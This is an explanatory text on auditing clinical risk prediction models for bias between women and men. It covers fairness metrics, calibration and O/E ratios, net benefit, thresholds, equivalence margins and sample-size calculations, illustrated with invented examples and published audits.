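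The hospital could still make the two sensitivities equal, but this would not correct any predictions, because none was wrong. If it referred only 350 of the 600 high-risk men, men's sensitivity would fall to 50%, and 50 more men with CKD would go unreferred. Alternatively, it could raise women's sensitivity to 86% by referring about 570 women whose risk is half the threshold.

### Choosing the measures

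Matos and colleagues found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies for their 2025 preprint. The published version, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), lists 63 metrics from 42 studies. Only 19 of those came from work on healthcare, and only one measures clinical usefulness. The preprint sorts the metrics by how far an auditor should rely on them, and its main judgments are as follows.

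| Verdict | What the auditor compares between groups | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | AUC | Only together with a measure of calibration |
| Recommended | Share flagged, among patients with the same legitimate risk factors | Only if no true difference in risk remains between such patients |
| Recommended | Subgroup net benefit | Suits decisions whose benefit lies mainly in true negatives |
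| Caution | Single-number summaries of calibration | Need a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discrimination |
| Caution | Sensitivity with specificity, or positive with negative predictive value | Depend on one threshold, and mislead unless reported in pairs |
| Caution | Share flagged, or average prediction, with no adjustment | Only if the groups should have the same risk |
| Caution | Sensitivity in the worst-served group | One small group with a chance result can decide it |
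| Inadvisable | Equalised odds, which combines sensitivity and the false positive rate | No clear way to combine them, and no clear gain over reporting both |
| Inadvisable | Overall accuracy or F1 score | A flawed model can score higher than a correct one |
| Inadvisable | Area under the precision-recall curve | Favours groups in which the outcome is more common |

Calibration is the most direct test for subgroup bias, but Matos and colleagues rate it "caution" because of the problems with reducing it to one number. Expected calibration error, for instance, depends on how the analyst groups the patients, and it treats overestimation and underestimation alike. Matos and colleagues regard calibration plots for each subgroup as fundamental. Their verdicts are judgements, though, and they did not test the metrics on data or in simulations.

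Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions about performance measures in general in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Van Calster and Collins also worked on the review of fairness metrics, so the agreement is not independent. The paper judges 32 measures by two criteria. The first is that a measure is proper, meaning that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the right one. The second is that it either measures only statistical performance or, if it assesses the value of decisions, properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignores true negatives, met neither.

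Accuracy is an improper measure, so it can rate a worse model above a better one. The perfectly calibrated model in the example classifies 80% of women and 50% of men correctly, while a model that flagged nobody would score 92% and 86%. An auditor who relied on accuracy would prefer the useless model and report a 30-point gap between the sexes in the good one. The same problem occurred with real data when Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Its predictions improved, but most of the improper summary measures got markedly worse.

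They regard four items as essential in any evaluation: the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome. An audit can produce each one separately for every group in the protocol. For a kidney model, auditors should use the O/E ratio and the calibration plot to judge whether a group's predictions are wrong, and can use sensitivity and specificity to describe the consequences at the hospital's threshold.

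### Net benefit for women and for men

With TP true positives and FP false positives among N patients, and a threshold t, the formula for net benefit is:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

In the example, where t is 10%, the model's net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160/9, or 0.022, for women and 0.120 − 0.480/9, or 0.067, for men. Referring everybody would give −0.022 for women and 0.044 for men, and referring nobody would give zero. Using the model is therefore the best of the three policies for both sexes. Ordinary net benefit works well for this kind of comparison.

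It is a poor way to compare the sexes with each other. Net benefit can never exceed the share of patients who have the outcome, so the women's maximum is 0.08 and the men's is 0.14. It also gives zero to both groups when nobody is referred, even though that policy leaves many more men than women untreated. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues restore the missing information in what they call subgroup net benefit:

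Subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1, and a group in which everybody has it and nobody gets treatment scores 0. The factor λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, so it would be 0.5 if early specialist care prevented half of CKD cases. The model would then raise the score from 0.920 to 0.931 for women and from 0.860 to 0.893 for men, shrinking the gap between them from 60 to 38 per 1,000 patients.

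Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to five-year predictions of type 2 diabetes for 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58, taken from a trial of a prevention programme. With no programme, White participants scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian participants 9,380. A model that included ethnicity raised the scores to 9,808 and 9,435, narrowing the gap by 48 points. When ethnicity was left out, the Asian group's score was 32 points lower because the model underestimated their risk. Enrolling a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but only by harming both groups. A narrower gap therefore doesn't prove improvement, and the protocol should require reporting each group's score before and after.

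The measure depends on assumed values for t and λ, which an auditor can vary to see whether the conclusion changes. It does not correct for outcomes that doctors record less reliably in one group.

### Fixing the threshold

The threshold should be based on the harms listed at the start of the protocol. Some developers instead choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that the index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implies that the best threshold equals the outcome's prevalence. In the example, maximising the index separately for women and men would give thresholds of about 8% and 14%, so a man would need a much higher risk than a woman to see a specialist, with no medical reason for the difference.

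A software default can be just as arbitrary. The 50% threshold that Nguycharoen's examples imply allows only one false alarm for each true case, which is oddly strict for a screening tool.

Experts may disagree about the right threshold. When collaborators of Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians in several countries about ovarian surgery, the reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A protocol can name one main threshold and a range around it, and the auditor can then plot net benefit for each group across that range.

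### How large a difference would matter

Without a stated limit, an auditor can call almost any difference either trivial or alarming. The limit can be based on how errors affect referral decisions. With an O/E ratio of 1.25, a patient with a predicted risk of 8% has a real risk of about 10% and should have been referred. With a ratio of 0.80, a patient with a predicted risk of 12.5% has a real risk of 10%. A hospital that would accept errors up to that size could set limits of 0.80 and 1.25 for every group. If clinicians think 8% and 10% are too far apart, the limits should be tighter.

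The same numerical gap can mean different things. Matos and colleagues contrast AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 in two groups with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60. The difference is 0.10 in both cases, but in the second, the model ranks patients in the worse-served group only slightly better than chance.

Statistical significance cannot replace a limit, because a small audit can miss a serious error and a very large one can find a significant difference that would not change anyone's care. Comparing the confidence interval with the limits is better. If the whole interval for a group's O/E ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25, the model passes for that group. If the whole interval lies outside that range, the model has an error worth correcting. If the interval crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive. The chance of a conclusive result depends on the number of patients, so the protocol should also justify that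 number.

### Equal performance or a minimum for everyone

The limits also commit the auditor to a position on what fairness requires. *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* describes the usual expectation, which is that a fair model performs equally well in groups defined by attributes such as sex or ethnicity. This has an obvious appeal, because it stops a developer from dismissing worse results in one group as good enough. Matos and colleagues acknowledge that a model can benefit every group and still pose a problem if one benefits less. Groups that start with less may also be the first to lose out as a model ages. They describe a ten-year study of surgical patients at US veterans' hospitals in which a pneumonia model's accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients. (Accuracy is one of the measures they advise against, so the size of that change is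 hard to interpret.)

The main objection to equality is levelling down, in which a developer closes a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves better. The hospital would do this by turning away 250 high-risk men. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that measuring fairness only as a difference between groups encourages levelling down, and proposes minimum standards that every group must reach. Matos and colleagues also favour a minimum acceptable performance over "statistical parity at all costs".

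A minimum also has problems, because someone has to choose it and a model can meet a low one despite a large gap between groups. The choice of measure matters too. Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because meeting them can require very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is. In the example, the model would fail a minimum sensitivity of 75% even though its predictions for women are exactly right. It would make more sense to require that the O/E ratio stay within its limits in every group, and that using the model be better for each group than referring everyone or no one.

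The two sides have little to disagree about on calibration, since correcting the predictions for women need not make those for men any worse. They do disagree when there is not enough care for everyone above the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening in which at most 3% of people could be scanned. Among the efficient ways of allocating the scans, the choice changed the score of the most deprived fifth of the population by up to 4.2 per 10,000, and the overall score by no more than 0.8. Favouring the most deprived would have lowered the overall score very little in this case, but for other diseases the same gain may lower it more.

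A reasonable protocol allows the model to be used only if it meets the minimum. It requires an investigation of any large gap above that minimum, but does not commit anyone to closing the gap by whatever means are easiest.

### Who signs off

Nguycharoen both built the kidney model and judged whether it was biased, which is common but unsatisfactory. Matos and colleagues call it unacceptable for a small, unrepresentative group to define fairness for everyone, and want patients, carers, clinicians and policymakers involved. They have the most influence if they agree on the harms, groups and limits before anyone has a result to defend.

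The protocol should also name a person with the authority to delay the model's deployment or restrict its use based on the audit results. It should specify what happens if the model fails the audit for a group or the result is inconclusive. It should set a date for repeating the audit, because performance can diverge between groups after a model enters use.

### An audit at Stanford

In 2021 and 2022 a team at Stanford audited two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year. The hospital wanted to know which patients should discuss their wishes for end-of-life care. One model was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, a supplier of medical records software, and the other was Stanford's own. The team tested both models in cancer wards and general hospital medicine, and also tested Epic's model in primary care.

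Waiting for deaths would have taken too long, so the auditors asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. A "no" counted as the outcome. This made the audit feasible but weakened its results. In primary care, Epic's model predicted deaths within one year, while clinicians identified patients whose death within two years would not surprise them. Because of this mismatch, the model's O/E ratio of 4.1 does not show that it greatly underestimated deaths. Some clinicians could also see the Stanford model's flags, and one occasionally consulted them before answering, which gave that model an advantage.

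The auditors compared groups by sex, decade of age, race and ethnicity, and sex combined with race and ethnicity. They reported no differences by sex in performance or calibration, but results did differ among other groups. In primary care, Epic's model flagged 37% of the patients whom clinicians had identified, but only 10% of those aged 61 to 70. In the cancer wards, it flagged 27% of such patients, but only 2 of the 22 Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other", and none of the 13 men in that group.

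If the model's true sensitivity for those men were also 27%, it would miss all 13 less than 2% of the time. This suggests a real difference, but the auditors examined many groups, and they counted hospital stays, so the same man could appear more than once. Two members of the audit team made every judgement in the cancer wards. Either the model underestimated these patients' risk or the two clinicians overestimated it. The auditors leaned towards the first explanation because the clinicians had identified similar proportions of patients across ethnic groups.

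The work took an average of 115 person-hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Processing and analysing the data took 48 of those hours, requesting the clinicians' answers took 24, an incentive scheme to encourage replies took another 24, and the answers themselves took nine. The team classed 40 of the 115 hours as iteration, mainly on code and presentation material, and estimated that a repeat without that iteration would take about 75 hours. All ten decision-makers who answered a survey afterwards said that results by subgroup would affect whether they used a model. Eight of them named poor demographic data as a barrier to making such audits routine.

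## Comparing women and men, and how many patients the comparison needs

Once the protocol is fixed, comparing women and men takes only routine arithmetic. Interpreting the result is harder, because an audit with too few patients can show "no significant difference" even when the model makes a serious error in one sex.

### From counts to differences

Suppose a hospital audits a CKD model on 1,000 women and 1,000 men who were not in the training data. The hospital refers everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more. The table shows invented results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

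| | Women | Men | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Cases observed | 80 | 140 | |
| Cases expected | 64 | 140 | |
| O/E ratio | 1.25 (1.01 to 1.54) | 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17) | See below |
| Calibration slope | 0.95 (0.73 to 1.17) | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.18) | 0.05 (−0.23 to 0.33) |
| AUC | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.85) | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.86) | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Sensitivity | 70% (60 to 80) | 83% (77 to 89) | 13 points (1 to 25) |
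| Specificity | 75% (72 to 78) | 65% (62 to 68) | −10 points (−14 to −6) |

The auditor starts with the counts because the precision of most other rows depends on the number of cases. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard error of the logarithm of the O/E ratio as √((1 − p)/cases), where p is the share of patients with the outcome. For the women this is √(0.92/80), or 0.107. Dividing and multiplying their O/E ratio of 1.25 by e^(1.96 × 0.107) = 1.23 gives the interval from 1.01 to 1.54.

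O/E ratios are easiest to compare by division, and the women's ratio is 1.25 times the men's. The women and men are different people, so the squares of the two standard errors add. This gives a standard error of 0.13 for the comparison and an interval from 0.96 to 1.62.

The women's interval excludes 1 and the men's does not, but this doesn't establish that the model is biased by sex, because the interval for the comparison includes 1. The hospital has fair evidence that the model underestimates women's risk, but only weak evidence that it underestimates their risk more than men's. The first finding is the one that matters to a woman deciding whether to see a specialist.

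The calibration slope does not show at which predicted risks the model is inaccurate, so the auditor also draws a calibration curve for each sex. These curves are unreliable in small groups. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves showed observed risks anywhere from 0 to about 30%. An auditor comparing one such curve for women with another for men could easily mistake a chance difference for bias.

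The AUC depends on how much risk varies among the patients in a group, so it can be lower in the sex whose patients have more similar risks, even if every predicted risk is correct.

Correct predictions can also produce unequal sensitivity when one sex has a higher average risk, so the 13-point gap in the table does not prove an error. The O/E ratio helps to interpret the gap. If the model underestimates women's risk by a fifth throughout, women with a predicted risk between 8% and 10% have an actual risk above the threshold. Some of the missed women would then have been referred under an accurate model.

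For measures without a simple formula, the auditor can use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of women and men at random from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If patients appear more than once, the auditor should sample by patient, keeping all of a patient's hospital stays together, rather than by single stay.

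### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Some audits check whether the two groups' intervals overlap instead of calculating an interval for the difference. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) called a gap in sensitivity or specificity substantial only when the groups' 95% intervals did not overlap. In the table, the intervals for sensitivity overlap between 77% and 80%, but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

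The overlap rule is too strict as a test of whether there is any difference. When two groups have equal standard errors, the gap must be about 40% larger to separate their intervals than to be significant at the usual 5% level. The rule therefore cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6%, but it also misses more real gaps. That might suit someone testing dozens of groups, but anyone who takes overlap to mean equality will pass too many models.

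### The interaction test

An interaction test asks directly whether calibration differs by sex. The auditor fits one logistic regression to all the patients:

log odds of the outcome = a + b × L + c × W + d × (L × W)

The log odds of the outcome are modeled as a + bL + cW + dLW, where L is the log odds of the model's predicted risk and W is 1 for women and 0 for men. The calibration intercept and slope are a and b for men, and a + c and b + d for women. If calibration is the same in both sexes, c and d are both zero, and testing them together gives a single p-value. An auditor who expects the same proportional error at every level of risk can set d to zero and test c alone, which usually detects it with fewer patients.

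The interaction test supplements the O/E ratio for each sex but cannot replace it, because it does not detect even large errors that affect women and men equally. If a model doubles everybody's odds, for example, c and d are zero and the model passes the test.

Developers also include interaction terms in prediction models, for example to let eGFR have a stronger effect in women than in men. If such a term is significant, the relationship between eGFR and the outcome differs by sex. This does not show that the audited model gets that relationship wrong.

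### Why removing sex from the inputs does not help

Suppose a developer worried about bias leaves sex out of a model, so that it uses only age and creatinine. A woman and a man of 55 who both have a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL will then get the same prediction. But her eGFR is about 75 and his is about 101, and patients in the Emirati clinics with an eGFR like hers developed CKD far more often than patients with one like his. The shared prediction is very likely too low for her, too high for him, or both.

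If the developer replaces creatinine with eGFR, sex returns through the equation, and other inputs can carry information about it too.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, demonstrated the general problem on computer-generated patients. Their models were not given 15 patient attributes, including sex, race and insurance. Even so, either sensitivity or the false positive rate differed between insurance groups by an average of 51 percentage points, because Roy and colleagues had built the disparity into clinical data that were correlated with insurance. The size of that gap is not evidence about real hospitals, but the mechanism does not depend on the simulated numbers.

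The audit data still need a column for sex even when the model doesn't use it, because without one nobody can compare the model's results for women and men.

### Liver disease models that missed more women

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, re-examined models built on the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, a public dataset that many developers use. It has records for 441 men and 142 women, 583 patients in all, of whom 416 have liver disease. Straw and Wu rebuilt four published kinds of model, training on a random 70% of the data and testing on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

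The false negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom a model misses, or 1 minus the sensitivity. The table shows how many percentage points higher it was in women than in men.

| Model | Original data | Sex-balanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |
| Naïve Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |

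Balancing the training data narrowed the gap for the random forest, widened it for logistic regression and reversed it for the support vector machine. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding women to the training data will close the gap, and has to repeat the comparison afterwards.

The causes may also differ between models. Logistic regression missed a far larger share of women with liver disease than of men with it, but its AUC was only 2.9 points lower in women, and its false positive rate was 18.2 points higher in men. This suggests that it gave women lower predictions overall but ranked them almost as well as men. Calibration would help show whether those lower predictions were wrong, but Straw and Wu did not report it. The random forest's AUC was 6.8 points lower in women, so it seems to have been worse at distinguishing sick women from healthy ones.

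The p-values in the study are much too small. Straw and Wu ran t-tests across the 100 repetitions as if each were a new experiment, but all of them reused the same 142 women. Running 1,000 repetitions would have lowered the p-values further without adding any patients. The paper also describes creating synthetic patients before it describes splitting the data, so some of the test patients may have been synthetic.

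As a rough estimate, if liver disease was equally common in both sexes, about 100 of the women had it, and the confidence interval for a gap in the false negative rate would extend about 10 percentage points either way. Gaps of around 20 points are therefore probably real. The support vector machine's 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance, even though the paper lists a p-value of 0.04 for the matching gap in sensitivity.

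### A kidney injury model trained mostly on men

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained it on the records of 703,782 veterans. According to *Artificial intelligence for precision nephrology* (2026), it predicted 55.8% of the episodes that occurred in hospital and had an AUC of 0.921. The developers reported that the model performed worse for women, who made up only 6.38% of the patients.

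A team led by Jie Cao at the University of Michigan later studied whether more data from women would fix this. The team reconstructed parts of the model and tested the result on 278,813 stays at 118 VA hospitals and 165,359 stays at Michigan's own, according to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. The reconstruction used a set of 160 decision trees instead of the original's neural network, so the study is stronger evidence about the VA's data than about DeepMind's program.

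The reconstructed model performed worse for women at both institutions. For the most severe kidney injury, Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* gives an AUC of about 0.84 for men and 0.71 for women. *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women* (Fischer, 2022) reports that the model also overestimated women's risk in some circumstances, which comparing AUCs would not have revealed.

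Cao and colleagues then added ten trees trained on Michigan patients, who included far more women. At Michigan, performance improved overall and the gap between the sexes narrowed. But among VA patients, the AUC for severe injury was just under 0.83 for men and about 0.69 for women, a slightly wider gap than before. Without intervals, we can't tell whether the widening was more than chance, but the extra trees did not close the gap.

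The team matched women from the two health systems on their characteristics and still found a difference in the model's performance. They suspected, but did not directly show, that the VA treats women differently from men in ways that affect the records. Whatever the cause, a hospital that adopts a model corrected elsewhere has to compare women and men again among its own patients.

### Gaps in other directions

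A model can also disadvantage men. Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, audited JoRisk, their model of cardiovascular risk in Jordan. Its AUC was 0.854 in women and 0.757 in men. Its sensitivity was lower in women (76%) than in men (90%), but its specificity was higher in women (80%) than in men (49%), so it wrongly flagged about half of the men who stayed free of disease.

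They gave no intervals by sex. If half of the 935 test patients were women, the interval for the AUC gap would run from about 0.04 to 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. They also called calibration acceptable in both sexes, but they built the test set so that half the patients had the disease. In their less selected dataset about 5% had it, so acceptable calibration in the test set does not show that the predicted risks would be right for ordinary patients.

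A model trained on one sex can predict less accurately for the other, whichever sex it was trained on. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023), a liver cancer model trained on men had an AUC of 0.927 in men and 0.834 in women. A model trained on women to predict further ahead had an AUC of 0.838 in women and 0.773 in men. Training on both sexes worked better than training on either alone. But *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2026) found that training separate models improved predictions for men, while those for women remained poor. The available inputs may sometimes be less predictive of risk in one sex.

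### What a handful of cases can show

Nguycharoen's kidney model seems to have detected 15 of 17 cases, a sensitivity of 88.2%. If that inferred count is right, the exact 95% interval is 64% to 99%, so the model might miss almost no cases or more than a third of them.

With so few cases, the usual formula gives an interval of 73% to 104%, which is impossible because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a similar problem in simulations of a different subgroup measure. Tests that relied on the normal distribution had badly wrong error rates in very small groups and became more reliable from about 200 patients. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the outcome, so even a group of 200 may be too small for the usual formula.

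Splitting the 17 cases by sex makes the sensitivity estimates even less precise. If the test set had the same mix as the full cohort, about 6 cases were women and 11 were men. If the two missed men were the only cases the model missed, sensitivity would be 100% in women and 82% in men, an apparent gap of 18 points that depends on two people. The exact confidence interval for women would still extend down to 54%.

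### The minimum detectable difference

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that an audit of a given size would probably find. "Probably" conventionally means an 80% chance, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For sensitivity it is approximately:

MDD = 2.8 × √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/m₂]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities in women and men, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of women and men who have the outcome. The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84, which corresponds to 80% power. The formula follows from one in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023).

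The whole Emirati cohort had 20 cases among women and 36 among men. With a sensitivity near 80%, the detectable gap is 2.8 × √(0.16/20 + 0.16/36), or 31 points. It rises to about 36 points if the calculation allows for the greater uncertainty that comes with a lower sensitivity in women. If a model found 80% of the men who develop CKD but only half of the women, an audit of all 491 patients would still have more than a one-in-three chance of reporting no significant difference.

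Comparing O/E ratios is not much more sensitive. With the same cases, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the women's ratio were about twice or half the men's.

The next table shows what larger audits could detect, assuming a sensitivity near 80%. The last two columns use the Emirati cohort's incidence of 8.3% in women and 14.4% in men.

| Cases in each sex | Detectable gap in sensitivity | Women needed | Men needed |
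|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 points | 600 | 350 |
| 100 | 16 points | 1,200 | 700 |
| 250 | 10 points | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 12,000 | 6,900 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many patients, so the protocol needs to set a realistic minimum for the gap the audit should detect. Detecting a one-point gap takes more patients than most hospitals have.

The number of patients an audit needs also depends on the proportion who are women. Singh and colleagues show that the most efficient audit samples each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the measure within it. In this cohort, that would mean about 57% women, because fewer women develop CKD. An equal split would be almost as efficient. But if the measure is equally variable in both sexes, an audit in which 6.38% of patients are women, as in the VA data, needs about four times as many patients in total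 as a balanced one. An auditor with a large database can avoid much of this increase by including every available woman and only a sample of the men, which matters when someone has to check each record by hand.

### An age gap that was never significant

Roy and colleagues used their synthetic patients to test how often an audit detects a disparity of a given size. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. For every attribute, they recorded the largest gap between any two groups in either sensitivity or the false positive rate, and compared it with the minimum detectable difference for that attribute.

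The gap between age groups averaged 11.3 points but was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Roy and colleagues rightly conclude that the result doesn't show the models to be free of error by age. The average gap isn't evidence of such error either, because the largest of several gaps is always zero or more, so some gap will appear by chance even when a model treats every group alike.

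The gap between women and men was 3.4 points, the detectable difference was 15 points, and again no result was significant. Roy and colleagues had not built in any disparity by sex, so the finding of no difference was probably correct. The audit alone could not have shown this, because it would usually have missed a real gap of 10 points too.

A gap smaller than the minimum detectable difference can still be statistically significant. The gap for disability was 9.5 points, below the calculated minimum of 17, but it was significant for all 16 diseases. One reason is that the calculation assumes both groups are the size of the smaller one, which is too pessimistic when the other group is much larger. An observed gap also becomes significant at about 70% of the minimum detectable difference, because the definition includes a margin for samples that by chance show a smaller gap than the true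 one.

An auditor should calculate the detectable difference from the planned numbers of patients, before seeing any results. Afterwards, a power calculation using the observed gap only gives the same information as the p-value, so the confidence interval is more useful.

### How many patients to plan for

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider these numbers only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. They recommend deciding how narrow the confidence interval for each measure needs to be, calculating the sample size for each, and using the largest.

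The worked example is a COVID-19 model in a population where 43% of patients deteriorate. Estimating the AUC with a confidence interval of width 0.1 requires 347 patients, and estimating the O/E ratio with the chosen precision requires 423. Estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval of width 0.3 requires 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorate. If 5% of patients are expected to have missing data, the target rises to 999.

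These totals are for a single population, so an audit by sex has to meet the target in women and in men separately. The calculation for each sex uses that sex's own incidence and spread of risk. In the invented audit, the interval for the women's slope was 0.44 wide, and narrowing it to 0.3 would take more than 2,000 women.

Whittle and colleagues added formulas for sensitivity, specificity and other measures that depend on a threshold. In their examples, estimating these measures took fewer patients than estimating the calibration slope, and they expect the same in most cases. This applies to estimating sensitivity in one group, and comparing two groups takes more patients because both estimates are uncertain.

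All these calculations start from guesses about the model's performance. Riley and colleagues suggest repeating them with other plausible values, such as an AUC 0.05 higher or lower. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead replaces each guess with a range of values weighted by their probability, so that the sample size reflects the planners' uncertainty.

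### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

To clear a model, an auditor can check whether the whole interval for the gap between women and men lies within set limits, as the protocol does for the O/E ratio. The limit for a gap is called the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference the hospital would accept.

Singh and colleagues describe this as swapping the hypotheses. The usual test assumes the model is fair unless the data show otherwise, which they consider suited to outsiders trying to prove unfairness. A company or hospital checking its own model may prefer to start by assuming it is unfair and look for enough evidence to reject that. This is also safer for patients, because an audit too small to detect unfairness would pass the model under the usual test but not under this one.

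With a margin of 10 points for sensitivity, the possible results look like this:

| Interval for the gap between men and women | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 12 to 24 points | Important difference |
| −4 to 6 points | No important difference |
| 2 to 7 points | No important difference, although a small gap exists |
| 1 to 25 points | Inconclusive, although men's sensitivity is probably higher |
| −20 to 25 points | Inconclusive |

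The invented audit's interval, from 1 to 25 points, is significant by a conventional test, but the true gap could be trivial or more than twice the margin. The interval from 2 to 7 is also significant, though the hospital has already said a gap of that size would not matter. Many published audits would report the last row only as "no significant difference", which is technically true.

Showing that two groups are equivalent within a margin usually takes more patients than detecting a difference of that size. If a model has the same sensitivity, near 80%, in both sexes, an audit needs about 340 cases in each sex for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference falls within 10 points of zero. Detecting a real gap of 10 points takes about 250 in each sex. Some analysts use a 90% interval for equivalence, which lowers the requirement to about 275 cases in each sex but doubles the risk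 of clearing a model whose true gap is exactly 10 points.

A correct model can have unequal sensitivity, so the margin for the O/E ratio deserves more weight. The protocol sets the limits for this ratio at 0.80 and 1.25. The invented model passes for men, whose interval of 0.86 to 1.17 lies within those limits. For women, the interval of 1.01 to 1.54 crosses the upper limit, so the result is inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of passing a perfectly calibrated model, the audit would need about 195 cases among 2,300 women and about 180 among 1,250 men.

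Not every framework takes account of the interval. *RISED* (2026), a set of checks for medical AI before deployment, allows a difference of up to 0.05 in AUC between groups and excludes groups of fewer than 30 patients from the verdict. If the auditor compares only the estimates, the invented model passes with a gap of 0.02, although the data are compatible with a gap of 0.08. The minimum of 30 is also too low for a rare outcome, because at the Emirati incidence a group of 30 women would include two or three cases.

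When the result is inconclusive, the hospital can add records from other hospitals or wait for more outcomes. In the meantime, it can restrict the model's use if the protocol authorizes someone to do so. For an existing dataset, Riley and colleagues advise calculating the expected precision before paying for the data. The Emirati cohort had 20 cases among women, so even an O/E ratio of exactly 1 would have an interval from 0.66 to 1.52. That is too wide to fit between 0.80 and 1.25 whatever the estimate, so no model could pass for women on those data.

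## Why equal performance in women and men does not clear other groups

Even if a larger audit established that a model's O/E ratio was almost exactly 1 in both women and men, the model could still be wrong for all of them. Each sex's ratio is an average over people with very different kidney function, so overestimates of risk in some people can cancel out underestimates in others.

### Two invented models

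A hospital tests a model on 200 women and 200 men. Half of each sex have a low initial eGFR and half a high one, giving four cells of 100 patients each. The model predicts 20 outcomes in every cell. The table shows the outcomes that occurred, with O/E ratios in brackets.

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low eGFR | 30 (1.5) | 30 (1.5) | 60 (1.5) |
| High eGFR | 10 (0.5) | 10 (0.5) | 20 (0.5) |
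| Both bands | 40 (1.0) | 40 (1.0) | 80 (1.0) |

The model predicted 40 outcomes in women and 40 in men, and each group had 40, so an audit by sex would show no error. But among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk is 30% for those with a low eGFR and 10% for those with a high eGFR. Comparing the two eGFR bands reveals this error.

A second model makes the same predictions for another 400 patients:

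| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low eGFR | 10 (0.5) | 30 (1.5) | 40 (1.0) |
| High eGFR | 30 (1.5) | 10 (0.5) | 40 (1.0) |
| Both bands | 40 (1.0) | 40 (1.0) | 80 (1.0) |

This model passes an audit by sex and an audit by eGFR band, but it is wrong for every combination of sex and eGFR band. An auditor will notice the errors only by examining the two variables together.

A calibration plot for each sex might show signs of these errors. Real kidney models predict higher risks at low eGFR, so the first error would tend to push the calibration slope above 1 in both sexes, and the second would tend to push it above 1 in men and below 1 in women. But predictions also depend on age, diabetes and many other factors, which obscure this pattern, and the slope would not identify eGFR as the source. If all the predictions were 20%, each plot would be a single point on the diagonal.

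### What the averages leave open

A group's O/E ratio is the average of the ratios of its parts, each weighted by its share of the expected outcomes. For the women in the tables:

O/E (women) = ½ × O/E (low eGFR) + ½ × O/E (high eGFR)

When the left side is 1, the two ratios could both be 1, but they could also be 1.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 1.8. In general, averages over one grouping do not determine the values in another. However, if the ratio is 1 in every cell, it is 1 for each sex and each band.

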